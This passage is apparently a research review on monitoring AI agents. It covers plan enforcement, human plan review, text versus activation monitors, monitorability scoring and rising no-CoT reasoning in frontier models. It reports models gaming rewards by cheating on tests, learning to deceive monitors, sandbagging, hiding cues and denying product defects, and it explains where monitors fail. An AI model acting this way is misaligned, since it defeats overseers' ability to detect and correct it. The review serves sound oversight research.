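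Oota and colleagues measured task completion but did not test any attacks. One of their programs writes a complete plan at the start and follows it without replanning. The table compares the percentage of tasks each model completed without a plan and with this program.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 → 55.6 | 53.5 → 55.0 | 11.2 → 51.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 → 37.2 | 17.9 → 30.3 | 12.7 → 24.7 |
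| WebArena | 45.5 → 37.2 | 33.2 → 36.4 | 31.8 → 29.0 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 → 4.8 | 4.2 → 3.6 | 5.1 → 14.7 |

The largest loss was DeepSeek's on WebArena, where the share of tasks it completed fell by 8.3 percentage points, a relative drop of about 18%. But the fixed plan helped in seven of the twelve comparisons, sometimes by a lot, and the gains were largest for Gemma, which did very badly on some tasks without a plan. DeepSeek did worse with a fixed plan on three of the four sets of tasks. Fixed plans may therefore hurt capable models more, since these models have more to gain from adapting, but three models are too few to establish this.

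A version that could revise its plan scored 4 to 11 points higher than the fixed-plan version on ALFWorld, but lower on SWE-bench for two of the models. The effect of giving up revision therefore depends on the task. These figures also don't include any performance lost by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, so they don't measure the effect of a full security design.

Even when software enforces the order of the steps, the agent may not finish them. Limited to 24 actions, DeepSeek and Qwen completed about 30% of the steps in their fixed plans on SWE-bench and finished the whole plan in only 1% of runs. DeepSeek still fixed 37% of the bugs. An overseer who approved one of these plans would have known what the agent might do, but not how much of the plan it would complete. Safety checks at the end of a plan are the most likely to be left undone.

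### People who review plans

Some scaffolds ask a person to approve the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well this works with 248 participants and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very outdated. The six simulated tasks included paying a credit card bill, exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant's original plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

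The researchers divided participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could supervise each action as the assistant carried it out. Those who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps, while the others had to accept it. Those who could supervise could approve each action, ask for a different one or specify it themselves.

All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as well calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that experts had given the top score of 5, or distrusted a plan with a lower score. They expected people who worked on a plan to become more critical of it, as programmers do when they look for bugs.

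Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which could improve the results, but on some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Involvement also did not make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues suggest that some wrong plans were plausible enough to win people's trust. Participants who were more involved found the work more demanding and felt less confident in their decisions.

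A plan can make sense to a reader and still fail. For example, the software turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step described two, it might carry out only one. To catch this error, a reviewer has to know how the software converts steps into actions, which the participants had learned only from a short tutorial.

These flaws were unintentional errors by a weak model, and no participant reviewed a plan that a model had written to deceive them. Newer models would make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice. A person who has approved many good plans may also stop reading them closely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even vigilant reviewers could miss data that an attacker has hidden in invisible characters.

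Reviewers may also be unable to predict whether a plan will work. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the ALFWorld plans without seeing what happened next, and its ratings were almost unrelated to success (no correlation was stronger than 0.18). Among DeepSeek's enforced plans, the highest-rated type succeeded 64% of the time and the lowest-rated type 91%.

A reviewer can check what a plan permits more easily than whether the plan is good. Anyone can see that the calendar plan allows one email to one named person. This check is much more useful if the software enforces the plan. If the plan is only advisory or declared, the agent may email someone else even after the reviewer approves the plan.

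## Monitors compared: actions, reasoning text and activations

Agents often depart from their written plans, so an overseer who has approved a plan still needs to monitor the agent as it works. Researchers have compared action monitors with reasoning-text monitors on leading models, but most direct comparisons of reasoning-text monitors with activation monitors used much smaller models.

### OpenAI's evaluations

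OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which measure how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour. They are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change the model's prompt or environment, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can find evidence that the change affected the model's behaviour.
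- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use a property that researchers can check in the output, such as whether a coding agent cheated. The monitor has to predict that property.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped more when it could read that reasoning. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models of the time could be monitored fairly easily, but not perfectly. One clear exception was Scruples, which tests whether reasoning reveals that a model changed its answer to please the user (sycophancy).

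Part of this advantage comes from the design of the intervention evaluations. If a model answers "C", the answer looks the same whether or not a hint caused it, so a monitor that sees only the answer has little evidence of the hint's influence. Outcome-property evaluations are a fairer comparison for an overseer who wants to catch misconduct, because an agent's actions can contain direct evidence of it, such as an edited test file. Process evaluations come closest to testing whether a monitor can recover a plan, but they cover steps that the model has already taken.

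OpenAI did not include activation monitors in the comparison, though it notes that researchers could use the same evaluations to test them.

### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's g-mean² score combines sensitivity, the share of real cases that the monitor flags, with specificity, the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the score's simplest form, which is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

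Sensitivity is hard to measure in an intervention evaluation because nobody can tell which answers the hint caused. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% of runs with it. The hint must then have caused at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75%, of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint. If the monitor flags 60% of all the hinted answers in those runs, its estimated sensitivity is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%.

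In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this method gives only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that a monitor catches. For example, suppose a hint caused 75 of 100 hinted answers, and the monitor flagged 60 of the 100. If all 60 flags are on answers that the hint caused, the monitor caught 80% of them. But if 25 of the flags are on the 25 answers that the model would have given anyway, the monitor caught only 35 of the 75, or 47%.

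This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to mention influences on its answers. After training, the model's monitorability score on one set of logic questions rose by 12 points under the upper bound but fell by 6 under the lower bound. OpenAI's researchers published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

Chance can also distort the score. A hint with no real effect will still seem to have a positive one on about half of the questions, and the original method kept all of those. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 60% of each question's runs to decide whether the hint has a clear effect, and the other 40% to calculate the score.

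The change removed a false alarm about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). During one training run, a model mostly stopped sandbagging, and many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. This had made the model seem harder to monitor for sandbagging. Under the new method, the researchers reported no score for the later part of training because too few questions qualified.

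The filter selects questions based on how each model responds, so two models can be scored on different questions. This is a problem when developers use the method to compare models, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does with Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash, a rival of similar size.

A model can get a high score without writing down everything it computes. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't write out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. A monitor that knows the answer can still follow the calculation.

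### Longer reasoning and smaller models

OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, while in hint tests the reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it. Both can be true because OpenAI compared levels of reasoning effort and the hint tests compared individual responses. Raising a model's effort can make its reasoning more informative on average, even though any one long response may still leave things out.

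OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations.

An overseer could therefore choose the smaller model and let it think for longer. This requires more computation or gives up a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only on maths, science and coding.

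Overseers can also get more text by questioning the model afterwards. OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and answer in context and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short, and repeated questions improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor could read only the model's replies and not the new reasoning behind them, apparently because the models revealed more in that reasoning than in their replies.

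Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability, which rose in the early steps. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that other models made similar early gains, but that these depended strongly on the training data. The results from 2025 may not hold for newer models, since OpenAI's evaluations found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than earlier models.

### Readable and hidden reasoning

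The closest direct test of readable against hidden reasoning is by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They used four kinds of model, all based on a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters:

- a model that answers without reasoning
- a model that writes its reasoning as text
- CODI, which reasons in continuous vectors and learns mainly from the answers and activations of a model that writes its steps
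- SIM-CoT, which is similar but also has a decoder that learns to turn each vector into the corresponding written step

The monitor had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. The prompt suggested the correct answer in a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A model counted as relying on the hint only if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it.

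Ferreira and colleagues had good reason to make the hint correct. A small model would rarely arrive at a particular wrong answer by itself, so a monitor could detect reliance on a wrong hint by checking whether the answer matched it. With a correct hint, the monitor has to distinguish a model that solved the problem from one that copied the solution.

The original models did not use the hints consistently. On the maths problems, CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all the models to use hints and saved versions that relied on them to different degrees. In the final versions, accuracy with the hint was above 90%, while accuracy without it hardly changed.

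They tested several monitors. They prompted Qwen3-14B, without fine-tuning it, to judge the written reasoning. They also fine-tuned language models on labelled examples to act as monitors. For CODI and SIM-CoT, these fine-tuned monitors could read a rough translation of the hidden vectors into text. One translation came from SIM-CoT's decoder, and the other from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector to find the highest-scoring tokens. The last monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer tokens.

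The metric was AUROC (also called AUC), which measures how well a monitor ranks cases of reliance above the rest. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the dataset the monitor was trained on, and the second is for a new dataset of the same kind. The text monitors in the table are the fine-tuned ones.

| Model | What the monitor read | Maths | General questions |
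|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Activations | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Logit-lens text | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens text | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
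| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

In maths, the text monitor did as well as the probe because reliance on the hint often left a contradiction in the reasoning. When a model relied on the hint, its answer differed from the number it had calculated in the last step of its working 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it did not rely on the hint.

General questions produced fewer contradictions, because a model can write plausible support for almost any option. Only 26% of the answers that relied on a hint did not appear in the preceding reasoning, compared with 7% of the others. Ferreira and colleagues confirmed that contradictions matter by substituting reasoning from unrelated questions whenever the model had relied on a hint, which raised the text monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

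Attempts to make hidden reasoning readable helped only in maths, where the logit lens often recovered numbers from the calculation. On general questions, SIM-CoT's decoder turned every vector into much the same fragment, beginning with "People", even though the vectors had been trained to correspond to written steps.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's level of access matter more than whether the reasoning is readable. The maths results support this well, since the probe scored about 0.9 on all four kinds of model. On general questions, the probe was the most reliable monitor overall, but on new data its score for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

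The researchers trained these very small models to exhibit the behaviour, and the result covers only one kind of hint. The general questions may also be a poor test of hidden reasoning, because other studies found that removing the hidden vectors did not lower accuracy on such tasks. The probe read activations at the answer tokens, when the model was already answering. In an agent, an equivalent probe might detect a bad action as the agent wrote it, but the result is not evidence that it would detect a plan many steps earlier.

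### Looped models

Looped models also do more work in their activations, because they run the same layers several times for each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests whether extra loops make the written reasoning less informative. Its main models are two versions of Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which can run with different numbers of loops. The larger one has 48 layers and normally uses four loops, so each token passes through 192 layers, or 384 with eight loops.

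Each prompt contained a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and the monitor checked whether the reasoning acknowledged using it. In two stress tests, the prompt also told the model to hide the cue's influence or to avoid detection by a monitor.

With eight loops instead of four, the smaller model was harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks when told to hide the cue. Its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% in logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% in science and from 54.4% to 43.6% in engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline.

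In one logic puzzle, more loops changed how the model used the user's guess. The model had to match five students with five chapter titles, with instructions in the prompt to use the guess but hide this from a monitor. With four loops, the reasoning contained 22 passages about the guess, including one about how to reach the answer without relying on it. With six loops, there were six such passages, mostly using the guess as a check. With eight loops, there were none, but the model gave the same answer.

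Wang and colleagues found no sign that shorter reasoning or lower accuracy explained the declines. But they ran each question only four times, so chance could make a cue seem effective when it wasn't. To reduce this risk, they kept only questions on which the cue seemed to help at all three depths, which also let them compare the same questions at each depth. The logic task had only 50 questions even before this filtering.

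They also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When not told to hide anything, the looped model averaged 81%, and the others averaged 67% to 77%. The models differ in training as well as architecture, so the result does not prove that loops are harmless. Together with the Ouro results, it suggests that extra hidden computation can help a model conceal an influence when told to, but does not necessarily make its ordinary reasoning less informative.

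### Training models to write informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tested whether training can keep reasoning informative. They used three tasks in which a model could earn a reward by cheating:

- In a Python task, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see. A third, hidden test revealed whether the code worked more generally.
- In a maths task, the software accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
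- In a translation task, the model had to express a mathematical statement in the formal language Lean. The software checked only that the result was valid Lean, so a trivial statement would pass.

Models with 7 billion parameters learned to cheat, and in the maths and Lean tasks their reasoning became misleading even though training did not penalise honest reasoning. They wrote what looked like a real solution and then gave an answer that exploited a loophole. Rewarding them for satisfying a monitor made this worse. In the Python task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to deceive the monitor and resumed cheating.

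Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that makes the output more predictable. For each prompt x, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for reasoning z and output o is based on

log p(o | z, x) − log [average of p(o | zₖ, x) over all 16 chains of thought zₖ].

Suppose the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, but an average probability of 0.2 across the 16 chains. The difference in log probability is log 4, about 1.39 nats. If the output is equally likely after every chain, the difference is zero, because the reasoning contains nothing specific to that output. Nobody has to label the cheating to calculate this.

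With this reward, the model stopped cheating in the Python task and never started in the maths task. In the Lean task, it cheated less but did not stop. A language model also rated the Python reasoning from 0 to 4 for how fully it explained the output. The average was 0.81 after training on the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor's reward added and 2.60 with the new reward as well. Readability ratings were close to 4 in all three cases, so readable reasoning can still leave out most of the explanation for the output.

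A model might game this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B under several prompts, including one stating that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A language model classified only about 1% of them as deliberate attempts to game the reward. The researchers consider the effect minor, but the increase in copying suggests that a model can respond to the measure itself as well as to its purpose.

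### Repairing reasoning that has become uninformative

The same approach can partly repair a model that already hides its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* concentrates the reward on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises changes in what the model outputs after a given chain of thought, making it harder for the model to develop a private code.

One test used a 7-billion-parameter model that cheated on most Python problems while concealing this from a monitor. The new training reduced its cheating rate from 86% to 27%. The monitor's detection rate for the remaining cheats rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training a model only to write reasoning of the same length raised detection to just 3.9%. Even after the new training, the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheats.

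It worked better on a customer-support model that denied product defects. The monitor detected 39.5% of deceptive responses before the training and 93.1% of those that remained afterwards.

Part of the study compares text and activations on the same data. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model received harmful requests from three safety benchmarks. At various points in its reasoning, two language models predicted from the text so far whether the response would be safe, and a linear probe made the same prediction from the activations at the latest token. The table gives each monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe responses, before and after the reasoning model's training.

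| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3.5-35B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The probe beat the better text monitor in every comparison, by about 4 to 8 percentage points. It had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while the language models apparently worked only from a prompt. Making the reasoning more informative raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy to a level close to or above the probe's earlier accuracy, so it helped about as much as access to activations would have.

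Before training, the reasoning text misled monitors partly because the model sometimes wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that this happened less often after training, which made the written plan a better guide to the response.

Other rewards can undo such gains. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a penalty for length made a model abbreviate its notes on a series of coin flips until a reader could no longer tell what they meant. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring can fail even on tasks a model cannot do without its reasoning. Developers who want to rely on reasoning text will therefore need to keep measuring how informative it is during training.

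### The cost of reading internal plans

The probes in these comparisons detect a particular behaviour, such as relying on a hint. To read the content of a plan, researchers have mostly used transcoders and circuit tracing, which are much harder to use in routine monitoring.

Hanna and Ameisen needed a separate transcoder for every MLP in each model. Each transcoder has two large matrices, which together contain about 2 × n × d numbers for n features and activations with d entries. A set for Gemma-2-2B, with 26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and activations of 2,304 entries, would have about 1.9 billion parameters, not far short of the model itself. Larger models need wider matrices in more layers, and probably more features. Hanna and Ameisen had no transcoders for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so they could test it only by its outputs.

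Even with transcoders, the explanations are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method that Hanna and Ameisen used also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can trace how information from the first line of a couplet affects the rhyme but can't fully explain why an attention head retrieved that information when it did.

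Probes take far less compute to run, but someone has to label the training examples. Ferreira and colleagues could do this automatically by running every question with and without the hint. An overseer worried about sabotage usually can't label examples this way, because they can't rerun the agent with its motive removed. A prompted text monitor needs only a description of what to look for, so overseers can use it on a new kind of misconduct immediately.

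The labels may also cover too narrow a range of situations. On new questions, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, compared with 0.05 for the model that wrote its reasoning. All the new questions still involved the same kind of hint, so these tests don't measure how well a probe would detect a different form of misconduct.

Finally, an overseer has to know where to look for planning features, and in the rhyme experiments the right position varied between models. Hanna and Ameisen also found features for an upcoming number more often when the number was between 1 and 3. Developers would have to recheck any monitor that relies on such features for each model and kind of task before using it.

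### Putting activations into words

Tools that describe activations in ordinary language could avoid some of these problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method that Anthropic has used on Claude's rhyme plans. In this method, a verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original.

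This requires no labels, and an overseer doesn't have to decide in advance which plan to look for. Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

The training rewards a description for enabling the reconstructor to recover the activation, whether or not the description is true. Some false details may help with that or do no harm. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that with more training, descriptions became better at predicting what a model would do but also contained more unsupported details. The paper introduced a different training signal that kept the improvement in prediction and limited the growth in unsupported claims in three model families.

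*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that a description can distinguish an activation from others without explaining how the model uses it. If a description mentions "rabbit", the activation may represent a planned word, a word in the prompt or an option the model has rejected.

Another risk is that the verbaliser is only rewriting nearby text, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. A verbaliser that has learned to guess the words around an activation could produce a convincing description that gives an overseer no information beyond the transcript.

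To test whether a monitor can find something the text never states, researchers have trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had a verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. A single word that shapes everything a model writes is probably easier to find than a plan for several different actions.

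The same test also matters because each verbaliser learns to describe one particular model, and developers keep producing fine-tuned versions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that training a new verbaliser for every version would cost more than the audit itself. The method becomes much more practical if an existing verbaliser still works after fine-tuning.

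There appears to be no published figure for how often these tools describe a plan the model doesn't have, or miss one it does. Without these error rates, an overseer can use the descriptions as leads to investigate but can't set a sensible threshold for stopping an agent.

### Comparing both kinds of plan on one task

No published study appears to compare a latent plan with a written plan for the same multi-step task. The safety benchmarks come closest because a text monitor and a probe make the same prediction at the same point in the model's reasoning, but they predict only whether one response will be safe. The hint experiments study an influence on a single answer, which need not involve a plan.

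To compare monitors directly, researchers could use a coding agent that sometimes gets a chance to cheat several steps into a task. At each step, one monitor would read the agent's plan and reasoning while another read its activations. Researchers would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate, then measure how many cheats each one caught and how many steps in advance. They could also edit the written plan in some runs and the activations in others, to see which affected the agent's later actions.

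If researchers taught the probe to recognise cheating only from runs in which the agent wrote down its intention, it might detect only plans that a text monitor would catch anyway. They would also need runs in which the agent cheated without mentioning it beforehand. Even then, they could not be sure when the agent had decided to cheat, because it might have decided only when the opportunity arose. If the probe did not detect the cheating in advance, it might have missed a plan, or there might have been no plan.

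## Tests of frontier models: how much they now do without writing it down

The experiments that compared text monitors with probes used small models, which researchers had often trained to misbehave. Developers and outside testers of the leading models have instead measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control its reasoning text when told to. Each ability lets a model do more that a text monitor cannot detect.

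In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues warned, based on 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without intervention. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tracked them in its tests of unreleased models. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these foundations were weakening, some faster than expected.

### Measuring hidden reasoning in human time

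A model's no-CoT time horizon measures how much it can do without a chain of thought, expressed as the time a person would need for the same work. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors, measured it for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise the paper in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

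Their 43 benchmarks cover maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions, such as reasoning about scheming. Some questions need a single-token answer, while others need longer text or several rounds of tool use. The researchers used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

Every question also needs a human time, the average time people take to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Measured times already existed for some benchmarks, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate them from examples.

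They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. Such a curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of solving a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. Suppose h is three minutes and β is 1. The model would then solve 75% of one-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks. A horizon is therefore not a ceiling, and a model will sometimes do hidden work well beyond it.

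For GPT-5.5, the horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). The trend changed little when the researchers used only questions with measured human times or left out any one model. For individual subject areas, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in tokens. They ran o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight times on each question and used the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt as the measure of difficulty. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. This scale avoids guesses about human times, but it excludes questions that o3-mini never solved. That made little difference here because the models tested rarely solved those questions without reasoning. For a much stronger model, the scale would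 exclude the hardest problems it can solve.

The benchmarks include some factual questions, so part of each score reflects memory rather than reasoning. But Ward and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound. Reasoning models do not usually answer at once, and better prompts might raise their scores.

### Forty minutes of competition maths

If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even at the slow end of the confidence interval, it would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030.

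AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) includes results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, the model could solve maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model in these tests had managed problems estimated at about 6 minutes.

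Astra's result and the forecast use scales that measure different things, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that Astra is years ahead, even though the trend would not reach 40 minutes until the second half of 2030.

| | Ward and colleagues | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 benchmarks in several subjects | Maths problems |
| Whose time | People on average | Students who are strong at maths competitions |
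| Best earlier result | About 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) | About 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | About 40 minutes |

A strong competition student solves maths problems faster than most people, so a problem that takes that student 40 minutes could take an average person hours. This makes Astra's result more impressive than it looks from the 40-minute figure. Restricting the test to maths could make the result less impressive if models are unusually good at maths without written working. The success rates may also differ, since Ward and colleagues set their horizon at a 50% success rate, whereas 凤凰网 reports only that Astra solved problems of this difficulty.

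The ratio between AISI's own two figures is more informative because both are on the same scale. Going from 6 to 40 minutes is about 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly three years at 373 days each, and almost two years even at 246 days, the fastest rate for any subject. Unless the earlier tests badly underestimated the older models, hidden reasoning in maths improved much faster with Astra than the trend up to GPT-5.5. But one model's result in one subject is not enough to establish a new trend.

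### Why hidden reasoning is not the same as a hidden plan

Models that can do more reasoning without writing it down could form longer latent plans, but that ability doesn't show that they do. A maths test records only that the model gave the correct answer without written working. The intermediate results could all be hidden steps towards that answer, like "Texas" in the question about Dallas, rather than parts of a plan for later output.

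The time a person needs to solve a problem also can't be converted into a number of hidden steps in a model. A person works mostly in sequence, while a model can do many calculations in parallel or recall a fact that the person has to derive. On the star graphs, where each step depended on the one before, GPT-5.4 could search only seven steps ahead without writing. This result and the maths result could both be accurate, because a problem that takes a student 40 minutes may contain only a few steps that must happen in order.

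One-token answers don't test whether a model can maintain a plan through many actions, as an agent must. The longer tasks in *Think Fast* come closer, but the model can use its earlier output to track its progress, so success may reflect both hidden reasoning and visible working in the answer.

Ward and colleagues say they measured how much reasoning a model could do invisibly, not how much it does. Some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The researchers think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for complex long-term plans to gain power, such as colluding with other copies of the model. Astra's result weakens that reassurance, but only to the extent that skill at maths carries over to strategy.

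### Better prediction and less text

OpenAI's November 2026 study investigated which stages of development cause these changes. Among base models, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further, those with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

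This finding is awkward because the purpose of that first stage of training is to lower perplexity. A likely explanation is that people often write down a result without the working, so a model has to do some of the calculations in its activations to predict, for example, the answer page of a textbook well. If that is right, developers cannot easily improve prediction without also increasing hidden reasoning.

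draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two improve together and asks all the leading developers to publish how they are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. Such a correlation cannot separate perplexity from other things that improve from one model to the next, such as size and data quality. It could still be useful for forecasting. Developers know a base model's perplexity before they turn it into a product, so they could estimate its hidden reasoning ability early and plan its monitoring accordingly.

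OpenAI also found that some changes to the architecture improve no-CoT reasoning. Whether this explains Astra is disputed. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that may have made the model's reasoning less transparent, and draganover describes the reported design as a looped transformer. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes the report. OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this. The perplexity finding makes that plausible, because a model can come to need less text without anyone designing it to.

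The November study treats no-CoT ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because a model that could keep its reasoning hidden may still write it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore also reports direct tests of monitorability, under ordinary and adversarial conditions. According to the card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" than those of earlier models. Mills reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters he expected monitoring to keep getting harder.

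### Control over the reasoning text

A model that writes out its reasoning might still be able to choose what the text reveals. OpenAI calls this CoT controllability, the ability to control properties of a chain of thought (CoT) in ways that make it harder to monitor. Testing this directly is difficult because researchers would need a model that had its own reasons to avoid a monitor. OpenAI instead measures how often a model follows harmless instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters.

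OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced more than 13,000 tasks of this kind. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as GPQA or SWE-bench Verified, with one instruction about the reasoning. The 13 models OpenAI tested complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They had understood the instructions, since many wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply and still did not correct it.

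Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI also used software to find prompts that gave the models more control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. The company did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

Later results are less reassuring. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this at first because Google released the model before OpenAI's benchmark existed. The low scores in March therefore did not represent every leading model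 of the time.

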